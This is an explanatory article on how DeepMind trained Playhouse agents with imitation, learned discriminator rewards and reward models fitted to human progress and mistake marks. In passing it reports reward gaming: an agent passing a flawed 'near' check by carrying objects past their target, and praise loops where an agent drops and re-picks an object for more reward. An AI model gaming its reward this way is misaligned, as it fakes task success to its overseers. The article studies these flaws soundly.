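# Reward models trained on human judgments for interactive agents in DeepMind's Playhouse

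## The Playhouse and why its rewards had to be learned

Between 2020 and 2022, the Interactive Agents Team at the AI laboratory DeepMind built computer-controlled characters, or agents, that share a simulated house with a person, carry out the person's typed instructions, and answer questions about what is in the rooms. The agents first learned to imitate people. The team then improved them by trial and error, measuring success with a neural network trained on people's judgments of where an agent made progress and where it went wrong. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the final agent succeeded in 89% of live interactions, as judged by the people giving the instructions, and did significantly better than an agent trained by imitation alone.

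That was the last of four papers. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) introduced a smaller environment called the Playroom and a method for collecting human behaviour in it. It also combined imitation with a first learned reward, a numerical score for behaviour. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) moved to the multi-room Playhouse and presented the Multimodal Interactive Agent (MIA), which learned from recorded human play without a reward. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (May 2022) introduced the Standardised Test Suite, which tests agents on a fixed set of recorded situations. The November 2022 paper added the human judgments of progress and error, the network trained on them, and the reinforcement learning.

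### Rooms, controls and language games

The Playhouse runs on the Unity game engine. For each episode, a five-minute session, the program generates a new arrangement of adjoining rooms, such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom, and fills them with furniture, toys and household goods. The Playhouse has hundreds of recognisable objects, according to DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), a post that accompanied the last paper.

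The older Playroom is easier to picture because the 2020 paper lists all its contents: 23 small objects (a rubber duck, a hairdryer, a toy helicopter and so on), ten kinds of furniture, ten colours and three sizes. Each episode took place in an L-shaped room whose two longest walls measured between six and ten metres. Two to four pieces of furniture stood against the walls, and between four and twelve small objects lay on the floor or on top of the furniture. The L shape blocks lines of sight, so a player often has to walk round a corner to find out whether the room contains a yellow duck.

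Each player controls a virtual robot and sees the world from its point of view. People walk with the keyboard, look around with the mouse, and click to grab or drop an object. In the Playhouse, they can also rotate an object they are holding and push it away or pull it closer. They talk by typing into a chat box. The agents act through much the same controls, but they see a coarse image of 96 by 72 pixels, plus the text of the chat. MIA had no other information about the house. Its predecessors in the Playroom had learned partly from facts the team extracted from the simulator, such as which objects were in view, but the team dropped these for MIA.

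Two players meet in the house. The *setter* gives an instruction or asks a question, and the *solver* carries it out or answers. At first both were human contractors whom the team hired through Google's internal labelling platform. In the Playroom sessions, the team seated setters and solvers apart so they could communicate only through the game, and had them swap roles every half hour. Later an agent took the solver's place.

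The team had people play what it called *language games*, a name inspired by Wittgenstein, as a compromise between recording free play and scripting every exchange. It worried that people playing freely would settle into a few habits and take for granted the simple skills, such as identifying an object, that an agent has to learn first. Scripting every exchange would have required the researchers to foresee everything worth learning. In a language game, only the setter sees a short written prompt that names a type of task. The setter explores the house to see what is possible and then improvises. In one recorded Playroom episode, the prompt was to ask the other player to lift something, and the setter typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table".

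Some prompts came with a modifier, such as a request to refer to objects by colour or to use words like "near" and "far", which discouraged setters from simply naming things. The team also collected free-form episodes in which setters chose their own tasks. One setter told the solver to take any object and knock a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled near the clock, "or somewhere near it". By the time the team trained MIA, the Playhouse recordings contained 778,808 different setter instructions.

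### Policies, rewards and two ways of training

An agent of this kind works in small time steps. At step $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$ (here an image and any text) and takes an action $a_t$. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing actions based on observations. The Playhouse agents' policy is a neural network that assigns each possible action a probability $\pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t})$, given everything observed so far. The agent samples its action from those probabilities.

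*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy by supervised learning on recordings of people. The network receives what a human solver saw, and training raises the probability it gives to what the solver then did. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to define success. Its drawback, as DeepMind pointed out, is that it treats every moment of the recording as equally important, whether the player was crossing an empty room or closing a hand on the right object. A policy that copies people also has no obvious way to become much better than they are. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, went further and called it impossible to significantly exceed human performance by such imitation.

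*Reinforcement learning* works from a *reward*, a number $r_t$ that arrives at each step and measures how well things are going. The agent tries actions, and training adjusts the policy so as to increase the discounted sum

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Actions that lead to more reward become more probable. The method can find behaviour that no demonstrator showed, but only in the direction in which the reward points, so everything depends on where the numbers come from. In most well-known successes a program supplies them. Code can tell who has won a game of Go or StarCraft. A *reward model* is a neural network that takes the program's place: it looks at behaviour and outputs a score, and it has learned to do so from human judgments.

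### What a program would have to know

A reward for the Playhouse is hard to program because ordinary words are hard to turn into exact rules. DeepMind gave the example of a request to put a ball close to a box. Strictly, the ball is closest when it is inside the box, but the speaker probably doesn't want it there.

The team did write programs of this sort, as tests. A *scripted probe task* gives the agent an instruction from a template and checks the outcome in code. The appendix to *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives the rules for six. For "Put an X near a Y", "near" means within one metre. For "Lift an X", the object must rise above one metre, and the attempt fails if the agent picks up anything else first. For a question about colour, the answer must appear in a list of accepted words.

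These rules are all reasonable, but each easily gives wrong results. A one-metre threshold is strange for lifting a table, an example given in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents*. A solver who moves a chair out of the way to reach the duck also fails the lifting test. The rule for "near" has a worse flaw. It counts the task as done as soon as the two objects are within a metre of each other, so someone who carries the X straight past the Y and out of the door passes. People may call the same object "blue", "light blue", "cyan" or "sky blue", and an agent that picks a word missing from the list scores zero even if it has perceived the colour correctly.

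The team had people play the 2020 versions of these tests without telling them how they were scoring. They passed the lifting test 93% of the time, but the colour test only 73% and the positioning test only 65%. Some of those failures must be mistakes, but the tasks are as simple as "what colour is the chair", and the team's explanation was that players' intuitions about when they had finished did not always match the programmed definition. The counting test had a similar problem, and correcting its scoring rule after the fact could change the measured result by up to 30%.

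A flawed reward is more harmful than a flawed test, because a careful reader can discount a misleading test result, but reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards whatever raises the reward. Under the rule for "near" above, an agent could earn full reward without ever learning to put anything down.

One could patch the rules with a longer list of colours and a separate height for each piece of furniture. The team found that its checks continually needed such refinement, and they covered only six narrow task types. It is hard to see how one would write a check for a prompt that asks the solver to say what it is looking at, or to perform an activity of the setter's choice. Ambiguous instructions are also a problem. The setter who asked for the object next to the magenta table was apparently looking at a red toy aeroplane, but the solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also near the table.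 The team reasonably counted the episode as a success, since the words fitted both objects. A program that compared the outcome with the object the setter had in mind would have marked it as a failure.

The team later trained an agent by reinforcement learning on the six scripted checks. The agent did well on those tasks but poorly on instructions that people had made up.

### Scoring by comparison

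People can usually tell by watching whether the solver did what the setter asked, even if they could not define a word like "near" precisely enough to program it. The simplest way to use that ability would be to have a person give the reward throughout training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) noted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this is impractical because reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead collected a modest number of judgments, fit a reward model to them, and used the model to score behavior from then on.

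A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and indicated which was better, that they were equally good, or that no comparison was possible. Comparing clips spares people from inventing a numerical scale and applying it consistently for hours. To convert the comparisons into a number that reinforcement learning can use, the method used a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

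The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every item $A$ has a hidden score, or *utility*, $U(A)$. The probability that a judge prefers $A$ to $B$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(U(A) - U(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose $U(A) = 2$ and $U(B) = 1$. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a judge chooses $A$ is $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, or about 73%. If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%, and if they differ by 3, the option with the higher utility is chosen about 95% of the time. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict how often one player beats another from the gap between their ratings.

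Training infers the unknown utilities from the known choices by adjusting the network that produces the utilities until the choices people made come out as probable. The penalty for a single comparison is $-\ln \sigma(U(\text{chosen}) - U(\text{rejected}))$. In the example above, it is about 0.31 if the judge picked $A$, as expected, and about 1.31 if the judge picked $B$. An unexpected choice therefore pushes the two scores towards or past each other. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 10 to every utility changes nothing, and a utility of 2 has no meaning by itself.

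Christiano and colleagues defined the utility of a clip as the sum of the rewards that the model predicted for its steps. The agent practised against the current reward model while people compared clips of its behaviour, and the researchers refitted the model as their answers came in. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right choice is. With this method they trained deep reinforcement learning agents, whose policies are deep neural networks, to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The same formula is now the standard starting point for reward models in language-model training, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

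Two Playhouse episodes are harder to compare than two short clips of the same robot, because each episode has its own house, conversation and tasks. The team therefore eventually had people judge moments within a single episode instead.

Whatever the formula, human judgments of an untrained agent would also provide little information, because the agent succeeds at almost none of its tasks in the Playroom. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* argues that if the agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, someone has to watch about 1,000 attempts before there is a success to reward. A verdict of success or failure carries at most one bit of information on average, when both are equally likely. At one success in 1,000, the maximum is about 0.011 bits.

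Comparisons reduce the problem, since one failure can be better than another. The team acknowledged this but still expected learning to stall early on. The Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues give that expectation some support, although most of their runs used simulated judges that relied on the game's true score. They first trained the policy on human demonstrations and then improved it with a reward model fitted to comparisons. The demonstrations helped greatly on four of the nine games, and on two of those, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress. On most of the others, demonstrations made no significant difference. The four were mainly games in which a player has to explore a lot before earning any reward. A house where the first task is to find the right duck and carry it to the right shelf seems much more like those games than like Pong. The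 Interactive Agents Team therefore started with imitation, so that people would have behavior worth judging.

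## The imitation-trained agent and its first learned reward

As the team pointed out in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, a person's verdict cannot carry more information about an agent's behaviour than the verdict's *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. For an agent that succeeds with probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This formula gives the 0.011 bits for one success in 1,000. The rare success carries about 10 bits, but each of the many failures carries only about 0.0014. At $p = 0.5$, every verdict carries one bit, 88 times the average at $p = 0.001$.

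The limit applies to a whole episode, however long it is. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* applies the same reasoning to language models. A model that writes a million tokens (pieces of words) in one attempt at a task, and then learns only whether it passed, gets less than one bit of information. Reinforcement learning has still worked well on language models, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) addresses this puzzle. The entropy limits how much information a verdict can carry, but not how much behaviour can change as a result. Language models are also trained extensively by imitation before they receive their first verdict, which is the approach the Interactive Agents Team was arguing for.

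The team had another reason, which concerns where an untrained agent spends its time. The *performance difference lemma*, a result from reinforcement-learning theory, compares an expert's policy $\pi^*$ with the agent's policy $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi} = \sum_s \pi^*(s) \sum_a \big(\pi^*(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $V$ is the average reward each policy collects, $\pi^*(s)$ is how often the expert is in situation $s$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the reward the agent would go on to collect if it took action $a$ in that situation and then followed its own policy. The gap in performance is how much more often the expert picks actions that lead to more reward than the agent does, added up over the situations the expert encounters.

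A person fetching a duck spends part of the episode standing in front of it. To improve, the agent has to learn to grab the duck at that point. But an agent that wanders at random hardly ever stands in front of the right duck, so it gets almost no feedback on what to do there, and it would already have to be fairly good at the task to get there regularly. The team attributed the long plateau at the start of reinforcement learning to this circular problem.

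Every term in the formula is zero if the agent acts as the expert does in the expert's situations. Recordings of people contain those situations and what people did in them, so the agent can learn to act this way by imitating the recordings. The team called the resulting policy a *behavioural prior*. It already responds in a roughly human way, and feedback can then improve it.

### Cloning the Playroom recordings

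For the Playroom agent, the team recorded 610,608 episodes, each with a human setter and a human solver. Episodes lasted 55 seconds on average, with a limit of two minutes. The setter took about 26 seconds to look round and type a request, and the solver took about 28 seconds to carry it out. The team described this as roughly two years of interaction, which seems to count both players' time, since the episodes add up to just over one year. The setters produced 320,144 different utterances. The team kept a tenth of the episodes for validation.

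At each step of these recordings, behavioural cloning gives the network a penalty of $-\ln \pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t})$, where $a_t$ is the action the person took. The penalty is 0.69 if the network gave that action a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the probability was 1%. Training adjusts the network to lower the total penalty.

In most steps of a recording, people stand still or walk forwards, and a setter typically speaks once in about 2,000 steps. When the team trained agents to imitate every step, the agents' language stayed very poor however long the training ran. So the team cut each stretch of inaction down to two steps and spread every typed sentence over successive steps, one word at a time. The team also weighted language errors 50 times as heavily as movement errors.

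It then added two training tasks, or *auxiliary losses*, which gave the network something to learn at almost every step. In the first, the network predicted whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode. In the second, it predicted whether a named object, such as a yellow duck, was in view. The simulator supplied the correct answers for the second task during training, but the agent did not have them when it acted.

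Another weakness of a clone, even with careful recordings, is that it learns only from situations that people got into. If it takes a wrong turn and ends up with its face against a wardrobe, no recording may cover that situation, and its next action is then more likely to be wrong too. In the worst case, one wrong action spoils every later step, and the loss grows like $\epsilon T^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the rate of wrong actions and $T$ is the number of steps. If each wrong action affected only its own step, the loss would grow like $\epsilon T$. To learn how to recover, the agent has to act for itself, and it needs a reward to learn from those actions.

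### A reward for resembling people

The first learned reward in this line of work involved no human judgments at all. The team used a variant of *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), a method that Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016. It trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell human behaviour from the agent's. The discriminator receives a short stretch of an episode and outputs $D_t$, its estimate of the probability that a person produced it. Recordings of human solvers serve as positive examples, and the agent's own attempts as negative ones. At each step, the agent receives the reward

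$$r_t = -\ln(1 - D_t)$$

If the discriminator estimates a 10% chance that it is seeing a human, the reward is 0.11. At 50%, the reward is 0.69, and at 90%, it is 2.30. The agent learns by reinforcement learning to raise this reward while the discriminator keeps training on the agent's latest attempts, so the standard for a high reward changes as the agent improves. In theory, training settles when the agent gets into each situation exactly as often as people do, at which point the discriminator's best estimate is 50% everywhere.

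The agent still needed instructions during this practice. In the basic version, a second copy of the network gave them, acting as the setter. In the best version, half the episodes used *setter replay*, in which the simulator restores a recorded room and repeats the human setter's actions. The team also kept training the agent by cloning throughout.

The discriminator received the images from the solver's viewpoint and the text of the conversation, with about one second of history. With so many pixels, it could distinguish human episodes from the agent's in many ways that had nothing to do with the task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) had identified this as a critical weakness of the method: discriminators tend to rely on visual details that happen to correlate with the expert's recordings, so the reward contains little information about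 the task. In the Playroom, a discriminator could memorise that a patch of a particular shade of pink occurred in a certain human episode. It would then classify that episode correctly, but the agent would learn nothing from it.

The team therefore *regularised* the discriminator, making such shortcuts harder to learn. It randomly cropped, rotated, shifted and sheared the images, so that exact pixel patterns became unreliable but objects stayed recognisable. It also trained the discriminator to match images with instructions, as it had done with the agent, and scaled the human-or-agent part of the training objective down to a hundredth. The danger remained, and the team found that agents usually behaved badly after a discriminator began to give low probabilities to human episodes it had not trained on.

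The reward follows success to some extent, although its formula doesn't refer to success, because people in the recordings usually succeed. Raters approved 93% of the human instruction-following episodes. After a request to put a robot on the bed, for example, a human episode will soon show a solver with a robot near a bed. But an agent that fumbled in a convincingly human way would also earn a good reward. The reward was also high at the start of an episode, before the setter had asked for anything, because an agent waiting for an instruction looks much like a person waiting for one. The discriminator had only one second of history, so it couldn't check what the solver had done earlier in the episode.

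The team tested whether the reward depended on the instruction. In one episode, the solver had to take a white robot and place it on the bed, and the reward rose when it found the robot and again when it put the robot down. The team then changed the colour word in the instruction and ran the discriminator over the same images. (The paper's main text gives the new colour as red, but a caption gives it as blue.) The reward was lower at those moments, so the discriminator had learned some connection between the words and the images. However, this was a single episode, and it did not test whether the discriminator could judge success. A network that measured only resemblance to human behaviour should produce the same drop, because human setters looked round before they spoke, and instructions that don't fit the room are therefore rare in the recordings.

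### What each ingredient added in 2020

To compare the agents, the team had raters watch recordings and decide whether the solver had done what the setter asked. The table shows their verdicts alongside average scores on the scripted probe tasks, three of which test movement and three answers to questions. Each row adds one ingredient to the row above it.

| Training | Success according to raters | Scripted movement tasks | Scripted question tasks |
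|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning alone | 20% | 21% | 35% |
| With auxiliary losses | 37% | 40% | 49% |
| With the discriminator | 47% | 57% | 47% |
| With setter replay | 57% | 62% | 52% |
| People | over 90% | 81% | 79% |

The discriminator raised the movement score by 17 points but had no overall effect on the question score. This difference seems natural for a reward based on getting into human-looking situations. Walking to a duck and lifting it takes a long sequence of such situations, while answering "blue" takes one word at the right time.

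The raters' percentages have margins of about one point either way, but those margins account only for the choice of episodes. The team trained each kind of agent just twice and kept the run that did better on the scripted tasks, so some of each gap may be luck in training. Live play produced the same order, with 59% for the best agent, but it used the same trained networks, so it can't rule out that luck. Still, scores rose steadily from one kind of agent to the next, so the auxiliary losses and the practice with a reward probably added something.

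A smaller experiment showed more directly that the learned reward could improve a policy that already did roughly the right thing, but could not produce one from scratch. The team collected 40,498 successful human episodes of one task, putting a named object on the bed, and trained agents with different combinations of behavioural cloning, the discriminator's reward and auxiliary losses. Without cloning, an agent trained on the discriminator's reward never improved on its random starting point. With cloning alone, the agent learned to put things on the bed but apparently picked them at random. Cloning with the discriminator did reasonably well, cloning with the auxiliary losses did at least as well, and all three together did best.

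The prior could also generalise to a combination of colour and object that it had not seen in training. The team removed all of the roughly 23,000 episodes in which the room contained an orange duck, but kept other episodes with ducks or orange objects. An agent trained on the remaining episodes could lift an orange duck when asked, and name its colour, almost as well as an agent trained on the full dataset.

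By the entropy argument, even plain cloning was enough for a verdict to carry most of the information it could. A verdict can carry 0.72 bits at a success rate of 20% and 0.99 bits at 57%. If information per verdict were the only concern, the team could have started collecting feedback much earlier. But the team was also concerned about the raters' patience, since few people will keep giving instructions to a partner that fails four times out of five. The team also observed that the best agent often came close when it failed, which gives a rater something to correct.

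In 2020, agents that had practised with the discriminator did better at the tasks than the pure clones, even though they were worse at predicting what people would do next in recordings they had not trained on. This is awkward for imitation as a goal, because an agent that predicts people better is not necessarily more useful to them.

### The Multimodal Interactive Agent

The team simplified the training for MIA, the earlier agent's successor in the Playhouse. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* describes an agent trained without a discriminator or reinforcement learning. The team also dropped the object-in-view exercise because it relied on facts from the simulator. They kept behavioral cloning and the matching of images with text, and used a better network and more data. The new recordings contained 2.94 years of play in wall-clock time,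 with about four instructions per episode.

Suppose the setter types "put the yellow duck on the shelf". MIA receives the current image and the text. A *ResNet*, a standard image-processing network, converts the image into a 24 by 18 grid of positions, each described by 512 numbers. MIA splits the text into a sequence of word pieces from a vocabulary of 4,000, each also described by 512 numbers. A *transformer*, the kind of network behind current language models, then combines the two. Its attention mechanism can add information from positions in the image to each word piece, so "yellow duck" can be combined with information from the part of the image where the duck appears.

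The result goes into an *LSTM*, a network that carries a running memory from one step to the next. MIA needs this memory because it loses sight of the duck when it turns to look for the shelf. The LSTM's output goes to two more networks, one that chooses what to say, if anything, and one that chooses how to move.

MIA receives a new image 3.75 times a second. For each image, it produces eight consecutive sets of movement actions and carries them out without looking again. When the team removed this arrangement, performance fell, even though the simpler version had more parameters (66 million against 57 million). The team did not know why. One of its guesses was that consecutive images differ more when they are further apart in time, whereas very frequent images force the network to learn different responses to almost identical pictures.

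The matching exercise works as follows. Training proceeds in batches of recorded episodes. For each image, the network receives the instruction that went with it, and in a separate pass an instruction from another episode in the batch. A small classifier estimates the probability $M$ that the image and the text belong together, and the penalty is

$$-\ln M(\text{image}, \text{own text}) - \ln\big(1 - M(\text{image}, \text{other text})\big)$$

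A classifier that always answers 50% has a loss of 1.39. To do better, the network has to learn what "duck" and "yellow" look like. This helps because a solver told to fetch a yellow duck usually has one in view before long. The training is *self-supervised*, because the correct answers come from the recordings and nobody has to label anything. It is also *contrastive*, because the network learns by telling true pairs from false ones. The instruction stays in MIA's input until the setter types another, so nearly every step provides an example. Adding this task slowed training by less than 1%, and the agent did worse without it.

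MIA, trained on the old Playroom recordings, scored 20% higher on average on the scripted tasks than the earlier cloning agent, which had learned with the simulator's help. This is good evidence that the new network was an improvement. But MIA was not compared with the 2020 agent that had practised against a discriminator, so the result doesn't show whether a discriminator would have improved MIA too.

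The players who gave MIA instructions in the Playhouse judged that it succeeded in a little over 70% of live interactions. The abstract of *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) reports 75%, which is MIA's success rate as a percentage of the rate for human solvers. The players gave the sort of instructions they would have given to a person and did not try to make the agent fail.

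More data and larger networks raised the human ratings, and MIA learned new words quickly. The verb "clear" was missing from its training data and it could not follow an instruction to clear a table, but about an hour of demonstrations was enough to teach it. Learning a new object, a drum, took less than 12 hours of demonstrations.

### What cloning leaves out

An imitation-trained agent copies the typing errors, clumsiness and lapses of attention in the recordings, because the cloning penalty treats good and bad attempts alike as correct. A network that reproduced the Playroom players perfectly would fail about one movement instruction in 15, as they did. DeepMind noted that imitation-trained agents did not reliably take shortcuts or handle objects more deftly than an average player.

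Because imitation training weights every step equally, it can neglect the few steps that decide whether a task succeeds. People in the Playhouse recordings were idle 69% of the time on average, and each idle step counts as much as the one grasp on which a task may depend. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* gives the example of a T-shaped maze, where only the choice at the junction matters. If the corridor takes 99 steps and the junction one, an agent that predicts the corridor perfectly but chooses at random at the junction goes the wrong way half the time. Its average penalty is still only 0.007 per step, so training has very little left to correct.

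Researchers can adjust the weights by hand, as the team did in 2020 when it multiplied the language penalty by 50. That makes all speech count for more than all movement, but it does not distinguish the grasp that matters from the others, because which one matters depends on what the setter asked for.

Prediction on unfamiliar recordings, the usual measure of progress in cloning, was also a poor guide to how people would rate the agent. MIA's predictions of people's words on these recordings began to get worse during training, a standard sign that a network is memorising its data. But when the team stopped training at the point where overall prediction was best, people rated those agents lower than agents trained for longer. However, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that on the scripted task of putting one object next to another,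 cloning stopped helping after about 700,000 network updates. By then the agent was competent enough for people to judge, but the recordings still did not show which of its moments had been important.

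## How people marked progress and mistakes

Raters watched recordings of play and clicked to place a positive mark where the solver got closer to what the setter had asked for, and a negative mark where it made a mistake. The team trained the reward model on these marks.

### Three kinds of recording

Some of the recordings showed a human setter playing with a human solver, like the episodes MIA had learned from. In these recordings, the solver does what it should for long stretches. A reward model needs such examples, but it would have learned little from them alone about the mistakes it has to penalise.

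In other recordings, a human setter instructed an agent trained by imitation. Setters worked from 25 prompts, 15 for tasks and 10 for questions, combined with modifiers such as a ban on the words "bed", "door" and "window". These episodes show the agent's own behaviour, including its failures.

In the third kind, one person was the setter, an agent was the solver, and a second person, whom the team called the *co-pilot*, watched from the agent's viewpoint. When the agent was clearly failing, the co-pilot took control of its virtual body, finished the task, and then handed control back. Researchers call this arrangement *shared autonomy* or *shared control*.

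During a takeover, the program blocked the agent's own movements and words and fed it the co-pilot's actions as if they were its own. Otherwise, when the agent resumed, its memory would not have matched where it was standing or what it was holding.

In these episodes, a correction follows soon after a mistake, in the same house and under the same instruction. They also cover situations missing from the data for plain cloning, since a person takes over where the agent has gone wrong. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the team cloned only the episodes between two people, though it could also have trained the agent to copy these corrections. Raters marked the takeover episodes, which also helped the team find difficult situations for the Standardised Test Suite.

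Takeovers are also common in robotics. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) let an operator take over a robot arm at any time, which helped with unusual cases. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people supervise twelve robots. One watched the robots and called for takeovers, and the other steered them out of trouble by remote control. A model then divided the robots' own recordings into stretches of progress, idling, failure and recovery, and the team trained on the useful ones. The success rate rose 1.5 to 3 times as much as it did with training on the takeovers alone. The rest of a recording is evidently useful too, provided that its good stretches can be separated from its bad ones.

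### What the raters did

Playhouse raters saw the conversation and a video from the solver's viewpoint. They moved the mouse left or right to run the episode backwards or forwards, and clicked to place a mark. Raters were told to place a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or made progress towards completing one, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant.

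The team illustrated this with the instruction to "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom". The solver earns a positive mark each for picking up the orange duck, moving into the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf. It gets a negative mark for picking up anything else, wandering into a different room, putting the duck in the wrong place, saying random words or knocking over other objects. Most people would mind if other objects were knocked over, even though the setter never mentioned them and a scripted check on the duck's final position would ignore them.

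Raters chose which movements to mark, but they had to mark everything the solver said. In one of the team's examples, the setter asks for the ball to go in the box, and the solver replies, "The white or the red one?" This question gets a positive mark because it is relevant. A reward based only on the positions of objects would give it no credit, since it brings the ball no closer to the box. If the setter chooses the red one and the solver then says "Three beds", that gets a negative mark.

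The raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per episode. At five minutes each, the episodes add up to about 30,400 hours, with a mark every 21 seconds on average. If each episode contained about four instructions, as MIA's training episodes did, each instruction received three or four marks, roughly as many as the duck example would produce.

For comparison, Cabi and colleagues' annotators labelled 2,680 robot episodes of at most 20 seconds each, about 15 hours of recordings. Those episodes covered three fixed tasks, each with its own reward model, while the Playhouse reward model had to score attempts at whatever tasks setters thought of.

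On average, 1.2 people rated each Playhouse episode, so most episodes had a single rater and no second rating to offset a careless one. The marks also did not record how much progress the agent had made or how serious a mistake was. If the task was to put a duck on a shelf, picking up the duck counted as much as placing it there.

### Why the team did not compare episodes

Raters would have found it hard to compare two whole episodes and say which solver did better, because the solvers might have been doing different tasks. For example, one solver might find the right duck in a large house but drop it on the way to the shelf, while another correctly names the colours of three chairs. It is also hard to say what a reward model should learn from such a comparison. The team called this an "apples vs. oranges" problem.

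One remedy is to start both episodes in the same house and have the setter try to hold the same conversation twice. The team objected that in some settings, such as robotics, it is hard to put everything back where it was, and that long interactions diverge even from an identical start. If one solver asks which ball the setter meant and the other picks up the white one, the setter has to respond differently, and a few minutes later the two pairs may be doing different things.

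The first objection is weak in the Playhouse because the simulator can rebuild any recorded house. The second is stronger, but how strong depends on the length of the interaction. Agents in the Standardised Test Suite all continue from the same recorded situations, so raters could have compared two attempts at a single instruction. The team therefore had better reasons to avoid comparing whole episodes than to avoid comparisons altogether.

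Christiano and colleagues had shown raters clips of one or two seconds instead of long episodes, and raters needed only three to five seconds to compare each pair. The clips generally started from different situations, which they acknowledged made the answers harder to interpret. When clips were very short, raters spent much of their time working out what was happening. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. Two seconds of a Playhouse episode might show only a solver walking through a doorway, and whether that is good depends on an instruction the setter gave half a minute earlier.

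Comparisons between long attempts can be ambiguous even when both are at the same task. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that has to put toast on a plate. In one attempt it uses its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, and in the other it uses the spatula but drops the toast. The researchers had annotators name criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and compare the attempts on each one. On four real-world tasks, robots trained this way beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points. Each answer also took about half as long, because annotators could watch a pair once and answer several questions about it. The Playhouse marks don't separate criteria, so knocking over a toy and fetching the wrong duck produce the same negative mark.

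The team compared moments within one episode, so the house and the conversation were the same on both sides of the comparison. It took a positive mark to mean that the rater preferred the situation at that point to the one before it, and a negative mark to mean the opposite. This is the team's interpretation, since the raters only marked events and nobody asked them to choose between two moments.

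### Praise, blame and progress curves

Researchers had already tried positive and negative feedback on a single run, usually given live. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and praises or scolds it as it acts. Trainers in the Tetris experiment had to wait until a move was complete, then pressed "p" for praise or "n" for blame, several times if they felt strongly. If a trainer pressed nothing, the program learned nothing from that move, since the trainer might have stopped paying attention.

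This requires little of the trainer, but there are at least three ways to interpret a press. If a press is a *reward*, the agent should collect as much praise as it can over time. An agent praised for picking up a duck could then drop it and pick it up again for more. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) notes that earlier research often found such loops.

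If the press is a *value*, it already reflects where the action will lead. TAMER works roughly this way. It predicts how much praise each possible action would get and chooses the one with the most, without adding up future praise.

MacGlashan and colleagues argued for a third reading, as an *advantage*:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ has the same meaning as in the performance difference lemma, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the reward the agent can expect from situation $s$ if it behaves as usual. The advantage is positive when the action is better than the agent's usual behaviour. It shrinks to zero as the agent makes a habit of that action, so a trainer who follows this rule gradually stops praising the action. The learning method COACH uses feedback this way.

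In one experiment, people trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. The researchers had programmed the dog's moves in advance. For two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group, and in the third round it always behaved passably. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen the bad dog gave the first step of the third round an average of +9.8, while those who had seen the passable dog gave it −18.3 and those who had seen the good dog gave it −10.8. All three groups were judging the same step, so their feedback depended partly on what they had come to expect.

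Knox and Stone suggested that their Tetris trainers scold more and praise less until the desired move appeared, then reward it heavily. Feedback could therefore reflect the trainer's tactics as well as the quality of the move.

The Playhouse raters had less reason to shift their standards than people coaching a learner, because they were judging finished recordings. Still, a rater who had just watched a solver fail for two minutes might have marked a small step that they would have left unmarked in a better episode. Recordings also let raters go back and click on the right moment, while live feedback typically arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, a delay that COACH has to correct for.

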